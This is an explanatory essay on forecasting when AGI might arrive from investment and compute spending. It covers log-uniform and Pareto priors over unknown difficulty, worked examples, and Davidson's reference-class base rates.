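# Forecasting the probability of AGI from investment and compute spending when its difficulty is unknown

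## What the forecast asks, and the two ways spending bears on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means computer programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person can. Several large companies openly want to build it, and spending has grown quickly. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, mostly for data centres and chips, at $720–740 billion. Forecasters who want to use this spending to estimate the probability of AGI by some year can measure it fairly well, but nobody knows, even to the nearest factor of ten, how much money, computation or research AGI requires.

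That is less hopeless than it sounds. A forecaster can put numbers on ignorance, provided that she first decides what she is forecasting.

### What counts as AGI

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, defined AGI as one or more computer programs that match any person at virtually any cognitive task and cost no more than the person would. Here, AGI has the same meaning except when we discuss a source with a different definition. A collection of narrow programs that together cover all the tasks would qualify, but a program that matched people at ten times their wages would be too expensive.

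Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the same foundation, forecast transformative AI rather than AGI. *Forecasting transformative AI* defines this as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", and narrows it to systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Davidson's AGI would include such systems, so they cannot arrive later than AGI, and a consistent forecaster must give them at least as high a probability by any given date. Karnofsky gave them more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, while Davidson's central estimates for AGI were 8% and about 13%. The definitions explain only part of the gap. Davidson deliberately ignored almost everything about AI except how much effort people had made and that they had not yet succeeded, while Karnofsky also drew on other evidence.

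*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records, uses a stricter definition. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The price condition is looser than Davidson's, but falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay the date. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. Because that year is conditional on arrival this century, the chance by 2050 is roughly 40% rather than 50%. The figure is approximate because the medians of a panel do not multiply exactly.

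Whether AGI has already been reached also depends on how it is defined. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said of the company's new model GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither offered a definition or a test. Two months later an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, completed with the company's model Claude. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Elon Musk took this to mean that superintelligence had arrived, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that fully autonomous cars did not yet exist.

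In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick considered whether Anthropic's newest model was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. His answer was "almost", and he still found important parts of many tasks where the model fell well behind them. Davidson's definition of AGI sets a higher bar, "virtually any task", so AGI has not arrived by that definition. The forecast uses the fact that nobody has succeeded yet, which is informative only if people would recognise success when it came.

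A forecaster should therefore define AGI first, but should not expect small differences in the definition to change the final probability. Davidson concedes that his method might not give a different probability for a slightly easier or harder goal, because the judgements behind his inputs are too coarse.

### A threshold at an unknown distance

In a 2014 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that for some problems we lack a good idea of the difficulty "even to an order of magnitude", that is, to within a factor of ten. His examples included building an economical fusion reactor, settling Goldbach's conjecture (an old unproved claim about prime numbers), and machine superintelligence. He contrasted these with giving every child a laptop, which would be a huge undertaking but one whose cost a competent planner could estimate.

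He models such problems as having a threshold. Each problem has a difficulty D, measured in some input such as dollars, researcher-years or computation. The problem stays entirely unsolved until people have put in D units, at which point it is completely solved. Plotted against effort after the fact, success is a single step. Since nobody knows beforehand where that step is, the chance of success rises gradually with effort.

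Cotton-Barratt also offered a test for this kind of ignorance, which a forecaster passes if she is at most 30% confident that D lies between X and 10X, whatever the amount X. To pass, she has to spread her probability over more than three orders of magnitude.

He acknowledged that the model is a simplification. Some laboratories achieve more per dollar than others, and luck plays a part. The model also leaves out partial progress. This omission is less serious than it looks, because one sub-problem may account for nearly all the difficulty, in which case solving the others helps very little.

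The probability terms are easiest to learn from an example in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994). A letter is 80% likely to be in a desk with eight drawers, with equal chances for each drawer, and 20% likely to be somewhere else, so each drawer starts at 10%. These probabilities, held before the search begins, are called the *prior*.

Suppose the searcher opens four drawers and finds nothing. The remaining possibilities are the four unopened drawers, at 10% each, and "somewhere else", at 20%, for a total of 60%. Dividing each by 60% gives the *posterior*, the probabilities after the evidence. The chance that the letter is in the desk has dropped from 80% to 67%. The chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. This 17% is the *hazard rate*, the chance of success in the next unit of effort given no success so far.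 After seven empty drawers, both chances are 33%.

The *hope function* post on the forum LessWrong notes that the same arithmetic applies to a forecaster who checks every year whether anyone has created AI. The counterpart of the 20% is the probability that AGI is impossible, or out of reach of any effort people will ever make. Davidson's central estimate is a 10% chance that it is impossible.

But the desk example is too simple, because every drawer takes equal work. Suppose instead that the first drawer takes one minute and each later drawer multiplies the total time by ten, to 10 minutes, then 100, then 1,000 and so on. This leaves the chance per drawer unchanged but greatly changes the chance per minute. After one empty drawer, the searcher has an 11% chance over the next nine minutes, or a little over 1% a minute. After four, she has a 17% chance spread over the next 9,000 minutes, or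 about 0.002% a minute. The extra failures have raised her chance of success in the next drawer but greatly lowered it for the next minute. People who say that decades of failure make AGI either overdue or unlikely usually leave out how they think the difficulty is distributed.

### Spending as a cause and spending as a signal

Write z for the input so far and Z for the total that people will have put in by some future year. If AGI does not yet exist, the chance that it exists by that year is

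P(z < D ≤ Z) / P(D > z)

The formula divides the prior probability that the difficulty falls within the new effort by the prior probability that it lies beyond the effort already made. For the fifth drawer, this was 10% divided by 60%.

Spending can enter the formula in two places. It can act as a cause by raising Z, because money buys computation and researchers' time, which may carry the total past D. It can also act as a signal that changes the forecaster's probabilities for D, because people who know the field well may spend heavily only when they think the goal is close.

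Spending can bear on the forecast in one of these ways without the other. If a misprint in a budget law sent $100 billion to AI laboratories, the money would buy just as many chips as any other $100 billion but reveal nothing about anybody's beliefs. If a well-informed company committed $100 billion of its own and a court froze the funds the next morning, no chips would arrive, but the forecaster would still have learned something about what the company believes.

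Davidson's calculations treat spending almost entirely as a cause of progress. In an appendix, he lists as a drawback that none of his researcher-based models counts the recent fast growth in the number of AI researchers as evidence that earlier research went well, although he thinks it is. He does use funding as evidence when he argues that AGI belongs with other ambitious but feasible technologies, and so deserves a prior that is not too low. There he cites the several well-funded and prestigious organisations trying to build it, but he uses only the existence of their funding, not its size. His prior therefore already reflects some of investors' confidence, and a further adjustment for that confidence could count that part twice.

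It is easy to count the same spending twice. Suppose a forecaster works out from planned spending that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by a certain year. She then reasons that budgets this large would be twice as likely if AGI were near as if it were not (a Bayes factor of two), so she doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises her forecast to 18%. The second step is sound if the investors know something about D that she left out, such as unpublished results. But if they are confident only because they too expect ten times more computation to help, she has already counted that computation, and her update counts the same budget again. She also double counts if the investors are impressed by public test results that she already used to estimate D.

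### Why the size of a budget is not enough

Even when considering only the causal effect of spending, a forecaster can infer little from a figure such as $700 billion without knowing how much people have already spent without success and how far the plausible values of D extend beyond that amount.

Suppose she thinks that D could lie anywhere in the next six orders of magnitude and gives each of them the same probability, about 17%. Doubling the total spent so far covers 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so it has a 5% chance of reaching D. Another $1 billion would double the total if the field has spent $1 billion to date, but if it has spent $1 trillion, the same amount would raise the total by 0.1% and have about a 0.007% chance of reaching D. If the range were three orders of magnitude instead of six, a doubling would have a 10% chance.

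In two different models of a problem of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt found that the chance of success from one more unit of effort is roughly inversely proportional to the units already used. Davidson built this pattern into his method by counting percentage increases in researchers and computation rather than absolute ones. He found that if every additional researcher-year or unit of computation had the same chance of success, nearly all the probability would fall within one or two orders of magnitude of effort. At recent growth rates, that range would take about 20 years to cross, and nobody knows nearly enough to forecast AGI that precisely.

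Comparing new effort with past effort can make AI's short history look encouraging, but it can also make record spending look less impressive. By the usual reckoning, people have worked on AI only since 1956, so the coming decades could contain a large fraction of all the effort ever made. Karnofsky observes that a few more decades would offer little hope if people had been failing at it for thousands of years. Fitzgerald puts the lifetime capital spending of the same four companies at over $2 trillion, so 2026 adds roughly half to their previous total, an increase of less than a fifth of an order of magnitude. The increase for AI alone is larger, since much of the older money went on other things.

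The rule fails when a forecaster knows something definite about D. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with a predictable part that costs 1,000 units and an unpredictable remainder. Spending below 1,000 units cannot succeed, however fast it grows, but success may be quite likely soon after spending passes that level. A slow but certain method instead sets a ceiling on D, which puts a lump of probability at that method's cost. Whether anyone knows of such a floor or ceiling for AGI is one of the main disputes in the field, and a forecaster's view on it can matter more than another year of spending figures.

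### The steps of the procedure

1. Choose a prior for D that spreads over as many orders of magnitude as honest ignorance requires.
2. Constrain it with the record of comparable problems and technologies.
3. Convert past and planned money into computation.
4. Strike out the difficulties that past effort has already exceeded, rescale the rest, and narrow it further with estimates of the computation AGI needs and with observed progress.
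5. Spread the probability over calendar years, allowing for the chance that spending stops growing.
6. Ask whether the spending reveals anything about D that the earlier steps left out, and adjust only for that.

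## Choosing a prior for a problem of unknown difficulty

A *log-uniform prior* gives every order of magnitude of difficulty within a range the same probability. The main alternative is a *Pareto prior*, under which each further order of magnitude of effort has the same chance of success, given failure so far. The two often give similar probabilities for the next order of magnitude, but they diverge over larger increases in effort because only the log-uniform prior needs an upper limit on the difficulty.

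### The log-uniform prior

Cotton-Barratt derives the log-uniform prior as an approximation. He imagines someone who doesn't know D to within a factor of ten plotting her beliefs as a curve against the logarithm of D. The curve will be fairly smooth and cannot be narrow. It will probably have a single hump, unless she has several distinct ideas about how people might solve the problem. He then replaces the curve with a rectangle that runs from x, the lowest difficulty she finds plausible, to y, the highest. In his illustration, the rectangle stays within about a factor of two of the curve over the central range. He admits that this method is crude, but thinks it could improve on some current estimates.

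On this scale the width of the box is ln(y/x), where ln is the natural logarithm. All the probability lies inside the box and the top is flat, so the chance of success by the time effort reaches z is the share of the width covered so far:

P(D ≤ z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Doubling z always adds ln 2 to the numerator, so each doubling between x and y raises the chance of success by the same amount. Cotton-Barratt describes this as logarithmic returns. One extra unit of effort raises the chance by about 1/(z × ln(y/x)).

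As with the empty drawers, failure up to z leaves a shorter box, from z to y, and the chance that raising the total to Z succeeds is

P(D ≤ Z | D > z) = ln(Z/z) / ln(y/z)

The lower limit x has dropped out, so once effort has passed x, the forecaster no longer has to decide how easy the problem might have been, unless she thinks it may be impossible.

Suppose a laboratory wants a compound that blocks a certain enzyme, and its chemists think the search could take anywhere from 1 to 1,000,000 tests. They give each of these six orders of magnitude the same probability, about 17%, so they start with a 33% chance of finding the compound in the first 100 tests. If those tests find nothing, four equally likely orders of magnitude remain. A budget for 1,000 tests in total, including the first 100, would cover one of them, so its chance of success is ln(10)/ln(10,000), or 25%.

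### How much the upper limit decides

That 25% depends heavily on the upper limit of 1,000,000 tests. If the chemists had set the limit at 10,000, the same budget would have a 50% chance of success. With a limit of 100 million the chance would be 17%, and with a limit of a trillion, 10%. The 100 failed tests provide little evidence about which limit is right, because failure that early was fairly likely under all of them.

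The sharp edge of the box also causes trouble. If the chemists reach 100,000 tests without success and still believe in their limit, they must be certain that at least one of the next 900,000 will succeed. After that many failures, most people would suspect that the limit was wrong.

One solution is to spread belief over several limits. Suppose the chemists had begun by giving equal weight to 10,000, 1,000,000 and 100,000,000. Averaged over the three, the prior probability of first succeeding between 100 and 1,000 tests was 18%, and the probability of failing in the first 100 was 64%. Dividing 18% by 64% gives a 28% chance of success by the 1,000th test, given that the first 100 failed. Further failures would rightly shift weight towards the higher limits.

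The upper limit affects the mean difficulty even more than it affects the chance of success. After 100 failures, with a limit of 1,000,000, the median difficulty is 10,000 tests but the mean is about 109,000. Raising the limit a hundredfold multiplies the median by ten and the mean by 67. A forecaster should therefore report medians and the chance of success by a given total, and be wary of any "expected cost" for a problem like this. For AGI, the upper limits usually proposed come from estimates of the computation performed by brains and by evolution.

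### The Pareto prior

Someone who cannot defend any upper limit can assume instead that a tenfold increase in effort always has the same chance of success, however much has already failed. Say that this chance is 21%. The problem then has a 79% chance of surviving one tenfold increase, 63% of surviving two and 50% of surviving three. More generally, its chance of surviving an increase from z to Z is (z/Z)^a, which gives

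P(D ≤ Z | D > z) = 1 − (z/Z)^a

The number a is the *shape parameter*. A forecaster can set it by estimating the chance of success from a tenfold increase. A 21% chance corresponds to a = 0.1, 50% to a = 0.3 and 90% to a = 1.

For the enzyme, a = 0.1 gives 1 − (100/1,000)^0.1, or about 21%, close to the 25% under the log-uniform prior. The answers are close because one more test has a chance of success of about a/z under the Pareto prior and 1/(z × ln(y/z)) under the log-uniform prior. These are equal when a = 1/ln(y/z), which is 0.11 here. Cotton-Barratt suspects people will find it easier to guess the width of a box than a shape parameter, and this equation lets a forecaster convert one into the other.

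The gap opens as failures accumulate:

| Tests run without success | Chance from the next tenfold increase, log-uniform up to 1,000,000 | The same, Pareto with a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 21% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 21% |

After 100 failures, the Pareto prior gives a 40% chance that a million tests will not be enough. The median difficulty is 1,024 times the effort so far, or about 102,000 tests. The mean is infinite, as it is for every Pareto distribution where *a* is 1 or less. In *The Lindy Effect*, a paper on why things that have lasted a long time tend to last longer still, Ord (2023) warns that any calculation using such a mean depends entirely on possibilities far beyond the evidence, though he is less worried about medians.

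### The argument from scale invariance

The usual defence of both priors starts from the idea that if a forecaster knows nothing about the size of a quantity, her beliefs should not depend on whether she measures it in dollars or thousands of dollars. *Models of radial velocities and transit light curves* (2017), a work on astronomical data, gives the example of the lifetime of a new kind of bacteria, which could be anything from minutes to weeks.

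*Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* uses this idea in a short derivation. Let p be the probability density and β the factor by which the unit changes. The change must not alter the probability of any small interval, so p(D) dD = p(βD) β dD, and therefore p(βD) = p(D)/β. The density that satisfies this is proportional to 1/D, which is flat on a logarithmic scale.

Complete ignorance of scale leads to a log-uniform prior with no upper or lower limit. Infinitely many orders of magnitude cannot all have the same positive probability, because the total would exceed 1. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) reports that many people distrust the 1/D rule for this reason, although it is the most widely accepted answer to the question of which prior to use. The standard remedy is to treat the rule as shorthand for a prior that covers several orders of magnitude around the plausible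 values and then stops. The forecaster chooses where it stops, since invariance determines the prior's shape but not its boundaries.

Ruling out the difficulties below z does not help, because infinitely many orders of magnitude remain above it. Cotton-Barratt derives a Pareto distribution by assuming only that the prior is "scale-free", meaning that it follows a power law, with density proportional to 1/D^(1+a). Changing the unit of difficulty only multiplies this density by a constant. If a is above zero, the density beyond z has a finite total, and rescaling that total to 1 gives exactly the Pareto formula. This leaves a as a free parameter. Cotton-Barratt finds it hard to see how anyone could work out its value from first principles, and suggests estimating it from a very broad class of problems that people have solved.

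He credits the application to AI to Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*. They offer three justifications for the Pareto shape. The first is dimensional analysis, by which a forecaster with no natural unit of time should not end up with a distribution that has one built in. The second is a connection with stable distributions, which keep their shape when one adds independent draws from them, and most of which have Pareto-like tails. The third is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance that an unbroken run will end.

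Fallenstein and Mennen measure years rather than money, and they forecast when researchers will have a clear idea of how much work remains before AGI. This choice makes sense because a prior based on ignorance stops being appropriate once people have that knowledge. But their distribution can't be read as a forecast of AGI itself, which would come later unless someone stumbled on it without first knowing how much work remained.

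*New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Fallenstein's paper as concluding that a Pareto distribution should make people care much more about short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median would. For example, if a problem has been open for 60 years and the median forecast is another 60, the chance of a solution in the next ten years is 14% under a Pareto prior with a = 1, but below 1% under a bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years.

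### Why a = 1 is tempting, and usually too high

Two well-known arguments both imply that a is 1. For the enzyme, that would mean a 90% chance of success by 1,000 tests, so it matters a great deal whether the arguments apply.

Laplace imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown share of black ones, putting each ball back, and seeing only white. If every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next ball is black after n white ones is 1/(n+2). As Ord explains, the chance that the run continues then follows a power law with a = 1, so it will probably take about n more draws to see a black ball. The chance of drawing black is the same on every draw, and the estimate of it falls only because a long run of white is evidence that black balls are rare. Ord shows that the same pattern appears in continuous time if the hazard rate is constant and equally likely to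 be anywhere between zero and some maximum K.

The urn fits the enzyme search well, with working compounds as the black balls. But a chemist who considers every share of working compounds equally likely must believe, before any tests, that the first compound has a 50% chance of working, which nobody believes about a hard problem. If she rules out any share above one in a thousand from the start, then after 100 failures the chance of success by the 1,000th test falls from 90% to 34%, because she learns little from so few failures. A prior that puts more weight on very low rates produces a smaller a. Davidson uses a discrete model of this kind for AGI, based on what he calls beta-geometric distributions.

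The other argument comes from the astrophysicist Richard Gott, who used it to predict how long things last. He starts from a 1/D prior with no upper limit, rules out lifetimes shorter than the current age, and divides the probability of each remaining lifetime by its length. He divides by length because a longer life contains more moments at which someone could have observed it, so observing it at this particular age is less likely. This gives a density proportional to 1/D², which is a Pareto distribution with a = 1. Gott tested a version of the method on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within his 95% intervals.

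To use this for difficulty, a forecaster has to treat the present as a random point in all the effort that people will ever put in before success. The chemists have no particular reason to do so. Ord also shows that well-calibrated guesses can still be bad ones. If someone visited people at random moments in their lives and guessed that each would live as long again, half the guesses would be too high and half too low, as the method predicts. But a baby would be given a few more months and a ninety-year-old another ninety years. He notes that the derivation depends on "knowing exactly nothing". Any further information about the kind of thing in question will usually invalidate the power law.

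### When the forecaster knows something more

Neither prior works when a problem has a known minimum cost. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Doubling the total from $100 billion to $200 billion could have given an appreciable chance of solving the problem, but doubling it from $1 million to $2 million could not, because neither of the smaller sums would pay to distribute a vaccine to billions of people. A log-uniform prior that covered both doublings would have given them the same chance of success. Small early sums can be worth a lot if they attract larger ones, but for COVID-19 the larger sums were obviously coming anyway.

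The remedy is to apply the prior only to the uncertain part of the cost. Suppose the laboratory wants a usable drug, which requires safety work that costs the same as 1,000 tests, plus a search that could take from 1 to 1,000,000 tests. If the laboratory spends the equivalent of 1,000 tests in total, it has no chance of success. If it spends the equivalent of another 1,000, it has a 50% chance, because that covers the first three of the six orders of magnitude over which the search is uncertain.

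A slow method that is certain to work has the opposite effect. Suppose the chemists could always build a suitable molecule step by step, with as much effort as 100,000 tests would take. They think there is a 40% chance that nothing quicker exists, and they spread the other 60% evenly over the five orders of magnitude below 100,000. After 100 failed tests, the chance of success by the 1,000th is 16%. If they reach 10,000 tests without success, they have a 23% chance of finding a quicker way before 100,000 and a 77% chance of having to use the slow one. A Pareto prior would be wrong here because it would leave some probability on difficulties above 100,000 tests, even though success is certain by that point.

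The goal may also be impossible, and neither prior allows for that unless the forecaster sets some probability aside. Suppose the chemists start with a 10% chance that no compound blocks the enzyme and spread the remaining 90% evenly over the six orders of magnitude, at 15% each. After 100 failures, 60% is left for the four remaining orders of magnitude and 10% for impossibility. When these are rescaled to total 100%, the chance of impossibility is 14%, and the chance of success by 1,000 tests is 21%, compared with 25% if the goal is assumed to be possible. If the chemists already have an estimate of the chance that the goal is possible that accounts for the 100 failures, they can multiply it by that 25%. Here the estimate would be 86%, and 86% of 25% is 21%.

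The lower limit x matters again here because it determines how surprising the failures were. If the chemists' range had started six orders of magnitude lower, the failures would have ruled out two-thirds of it instead of one-third. The probability that success is impossible would then be 25%, and the chance of success by 1,000 would be 19%.

The effect of further failures on the forecast depends on the prior. Under the log-uniform prior with 10% set aside for impossibility, the chance of success from the next tenfold increase rises from 15% at the start to 60% after 100,000 failed tests, even as the probability of impossibility rises to 40%. Under a Pareto prior that starts at one test, has a = 0.1 and sets aside the same 10%, the chance falls slowly, from 19% to 15%. A forecaster who thinks long failure should lower her hopes for the next tenfold increase, and not only for the next dollar,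 has a reason to prefer the Pareto prior.

Sometimes people can tell that they are not close to solving a problem. Both formulas give the next unit of effort some chance of success, but Cotton-Barratt points out that even someone who doesn't understand fusion knows that spending another $100 on it today will not finish the job today. In such cases the forecaster can rule out difficulties just above the effort spent so far, as if people had already tried that much and failed. If the compounds tested so far barely affect the enzyme, and the chemists are confident of no success before test 300, the chance of success by test 1,000 becomes ln(1,000/300)/ln(1,000,000/300), or 15%. The chance by test 10,000 falls only from 50% to 43%, so this kind of evidence matters most for short-range forecasts.

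It is not always obvious how much failed effort to count. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models a solver who does not know which approaches are valid or whether the problem is easy or hard. A valid approach tends to succeed quickly on an easy problem and more slowly on a hard one. A lack of success could therefore mean that the problem is hard or only that the approach is bad. Suppose chemists test 100 compounds from one chemical family against an enzyme, and all of them fail. These failures are strong evidence about that family but much weaker evidence about the enzyme, so counting them as 100 units of general effort would overstate what the chemists have learned.

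### Is there any evidence for these shapes?

One objection to a Pareto prior over difficulty is that nobody has pointed to a set of solved problems that follows a Pareto distribution. Part of the answer is that the prior describes what the forecaster knows, not how often problems of each difficulty occur. Ord distinguishes a pattern in observed lifetimes, which data can confirm or refute, from a pattern in rational estimates. For the estimates, he thinks it better to ask which combinations of prior, model and evidence produce the pattern. That is fair, but it doesn't help the forecaster much, because she should still change her prior if records of real problems showed a quite different distribution.

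The existing records are mildly encouraging. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt looks at whole fields instead of single problems. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher found that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady pace while the resources going into science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show roughly the same pattern. In another essay, Cotton-Barratt explains that this could happen if a field's problems are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude of difficulty and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. Each doubling of total effort would then yield about the same benefit, so exponential growth in effort would produce steady progress.

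This is weaker support than it looks. Cotton-Barratt grants that the drug figures may have other causes, and that the rule can fail near the beginning and end of a field. He cites one study that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in young ones. Even a perfect fit would show only that a field's problems vary widely in difficulty, not where the range of possible difficulty ends for any one problem.

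Mathematics offers data on single problems. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) collected 60 conjectures resolved since 1600, along with others still open, and compared their ages with an exponential curve falling at 2% a year. An exponential curve in years means a constant hazard rate per year, but it is compatible with a Pareto distribution in effort, because the number of mathematicians has also grown roughly exponentially. If the hazard rate is h a year and effort grows at a rate g, the chance that a conjecture stays open for t years is e^(−ht), while effort multiplies by e^(gt). The chance that it stays open as effort increases from z to Z is therefore (z/Z)^(h/g), which is a Pareto distribution with a = h/g. With a hazard rate of 1% and effort growing at an assumed 4% a year, a would be 0.25, and a tenfold increase in effort would have a 44% chance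 of success.

The more serious objection is that solved problems are a biased sample. Estimating a from them, as Cotton-Barratt suggests, leaves out the problems nobody has solved yet. Suppose that a is 0.1 for each of 100 problems, and that people have raised the effort on every one a thousandfold. They will have solved about 50, roughly 21 of them during the first tenfold increase. Someone who studied only those 50 would conclude that a first tenfold increase solves a problem 41% of the time, twice the true figure.

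The reply is to count open problems too, recording only that each needs more effort than it has received so far. In the example, this restores the right answer, with 21 successes out of 100. The conjectures may show the same bias. The simple model in the 2012 paper uses an underlying rate of 1% a year, half that of the comparison curve, and we would expect a gap in that direction if the slower problems are still unsolved. Adding open problems does not remove every bias, though. A list of famous ones will include too many hard cases, because easy problems rarely stay open long enough to become famous.

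### Which prior to use

This table applies each choice to the enzyme search after 100 failed tests, with a budget for 1,000 in total. The original range is 1 to 1,000,000 unless a row lists a different one.

| What the forecaster knows | Prior to use | Chance of success by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| An upper limit she would defend | Log-uniform up to that limit | 25% |
| Several plausible upper limits | Average of log-uniform priors | 28% |
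| No upper limit, but a rough chance of success per tenfold increase | Pareto, with a set to match | 21% if a = 0.1 |
| A fixed minimum cost of 1,000 | Log-uniform for the uncertain part only | 0% |
| A slow method certain to work at 100,000 | Log-uniform below that cost, with a lump of probability at it | 16% |
| A 10% initial chance that the goal is impossible | Either prior, with that probability set aside | 21% log-uniform, 17% Pareto |
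| No chance of success before 300 | Log-uniform from 300 upwards | 15% |

Several rows can apply at once. If the goal may be impossible and success before 300 is also ruled out, the chance under the log-uniform prior is 12%. Someone who can estimate the cost to within a factor of two or three should use that estimate instead of either prior.

Working out the answer under both priors helps a forecaster choose between them. If the answers are roughly similar for the budget in question, the choice hardly matters. If they differ, she is probably relying on an upper limit, and she should ask what she would conclude if effort reached that limit and the problem was still unsolved. If she would simply raise the limit, she did not believe in it, and the Pareto prior describes her beliefs better. She then needs a value for a, and the natural source is the record of other hard problems, including those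 still unsolved.

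## Constraining the prior with reference classes and base rates

A *reference class* is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one that their success rate, or *base rate*, can serve as a first estimate. For AGI, the choice of class can matter more than the choice between a log-uniform and a Pareto prior. Depending on the class, the estimated chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 ranges from about 0.1% to 17%, before accounting for growth in spending.

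### From a record to a number

Davidson constrains the *first-trial probability*, which here means the chance that the first year of serious effort succeeds. He recommends listing several classes to which AGI might belong, deriving a constraint from each, and weighting the constraints by how relevant the classes are.

Ambitious projects almost never succeed in their first year, so he estimates the first-year chance from success rates over longer periods. Under his preferred settings, a first-year chance of 1/N gives a chance of n/(N + n − 1) over the first n years. In one of his made-up examples, people solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years. This implies a first-year chance of 1/61, since 20/(61 + 19) is 25%.

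Some historical records support only a lower or upper bound on the probability of AGI. If fewer than one technology per century has automated as much work as AGI would, then the chance of AGI in particular should be below 1/100 a year. A forecaster can use this upper bound without believing that the probability of AGI is close to it.

These yearly chances assume that AI gets as much effort as an ordinary research field. Davidson adjusts separately for the faster growth in AI researchers and computation, so the historical comparison does not depend on a spending forecast.

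### Davidson's four classes

The reference class that Davidson considers most informative is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field of science or engineering is explicitly trying to build. AGI fits because many experts think it is possible, some of them within decades, and because AI researchers have aimed at it since 1956. The supplement *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* lists past achievements, which took 78 years on average. For example, physicists did not know about electrons in 1895 but had completed the standard model of particle physics by 1970. Nobody had managed sustained powered flight before 1900, and by 1969 people had landed on the Moon.

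He draws three estimates from this class:

- **1/3000 as a floor.** He thinks it would be overconfident to give a serious field less than about a 3% chance of reaching a central aim in its first 100 years, or less than 1% in its first 30.
- **1/50 as an optimistic estimate.** This suits someone who thinks AGI resembles the quicker achievements on the list. It gives about an even chance within 50 years.
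- **1/300 as a conservative estimate.** This gives a 25% chance within 100 years. The average time on the list would suggest 1/100 to 1/50, but Davidson cuts the figure by a factor of three because the list leaves out failures. He also notes that AGI may be unusually ambitious, and may require thousands of specialised systems and several separate breakthroughs.

The list fits the class only loosely, because some of its developments were not goals when the work began. Nobody in 1895 was trying to complete the standard model. Davidson ends the history of the steam engine in 1860, when steam supplied 80% of American power, but the engineers who built the first commercial engine in 1712 were not aiming for that. AI researchers have to reach a particular goal and can't count whatever they find as a success, as researchers who explore freely can. Davidson gives this as another reason for caution,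 though he notes that his definition of AGI is broad.

Other technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 can be used to set a ceiling on the probability of AGI. If AGI has a substantial probability because a serious field is pursuing it, other ambitious technologies with serious fields behind them should too, and the total number of expected successes must be plausible. Someone who gave each of ten such technologies a 10% chance per decade would expect one technological revolution every ten years. Davidson supposes that there are ten, and expects fewer than half of one to succeed in a decade, which limits the average to 1/200 a year for each. His ceiling for the first year of a field's effort is higher, at 1/100. This is consistent with the lower average if the fields have already failed for some time, since under his settings 1/100 falls to 1/200 after 100 failed years. If he expected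 only a quarter of a success per decade, the first-year ceiling would be 1/300. He puts very little weight on these exact numbers, because both the count of technologies and the expected number of successes are guesses.

The frequency of technologies that transformed work and society gives a different ceiling on the annual chance of AGI. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson suggests two candidates in the last 10,000 years: the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. That is a rate of 1/5000 a year. But technology advances much faster now than it did in the Stone Age, so he assumes that the chance of a transformation in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This raises the ceiling to 1/130 a year. The chance of AGI could be lower because some other technology could cause the next transformation.

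This class quantifies the common objection that AGI would change too much to be realistic. Davidson finds it somewhat informative, but it contains at most two examples, possibly none as important as AGI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the adjustment for progress. The class is also evidence about difficulty only if technologies with large effects tend to be harder to build.

Of Davidson's reference classes, mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he considers them the least relevant. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and checked in 2020 which had been resolved. It included the open conjectures by using a Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard statistical method, and the results fitted a half-life of about 100 years. Davidson takes the chance of a solution in the next year to be about 1/170 and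 uses the same figure for AGI's first year. The comparison makes sense if AGI depends mainly on one deep insight, but he doubts that it does.

Even this record may no longer apply to mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its unreleased model Astra had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. The historical rate describes human mathematicians, so it will be too low if machines now solve conjectures faster. The size of the error is hard to judge from a list of solved problems without knowing how many the models attempted.

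| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI, 2021–2036 | Davidson's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious field is trying to build | 1/3000 to 1/50, central 1/300 | 0.5% to 12%, central 4% | Most informative |
| Technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9% | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | Somewhat informative |
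| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% | Least informative |

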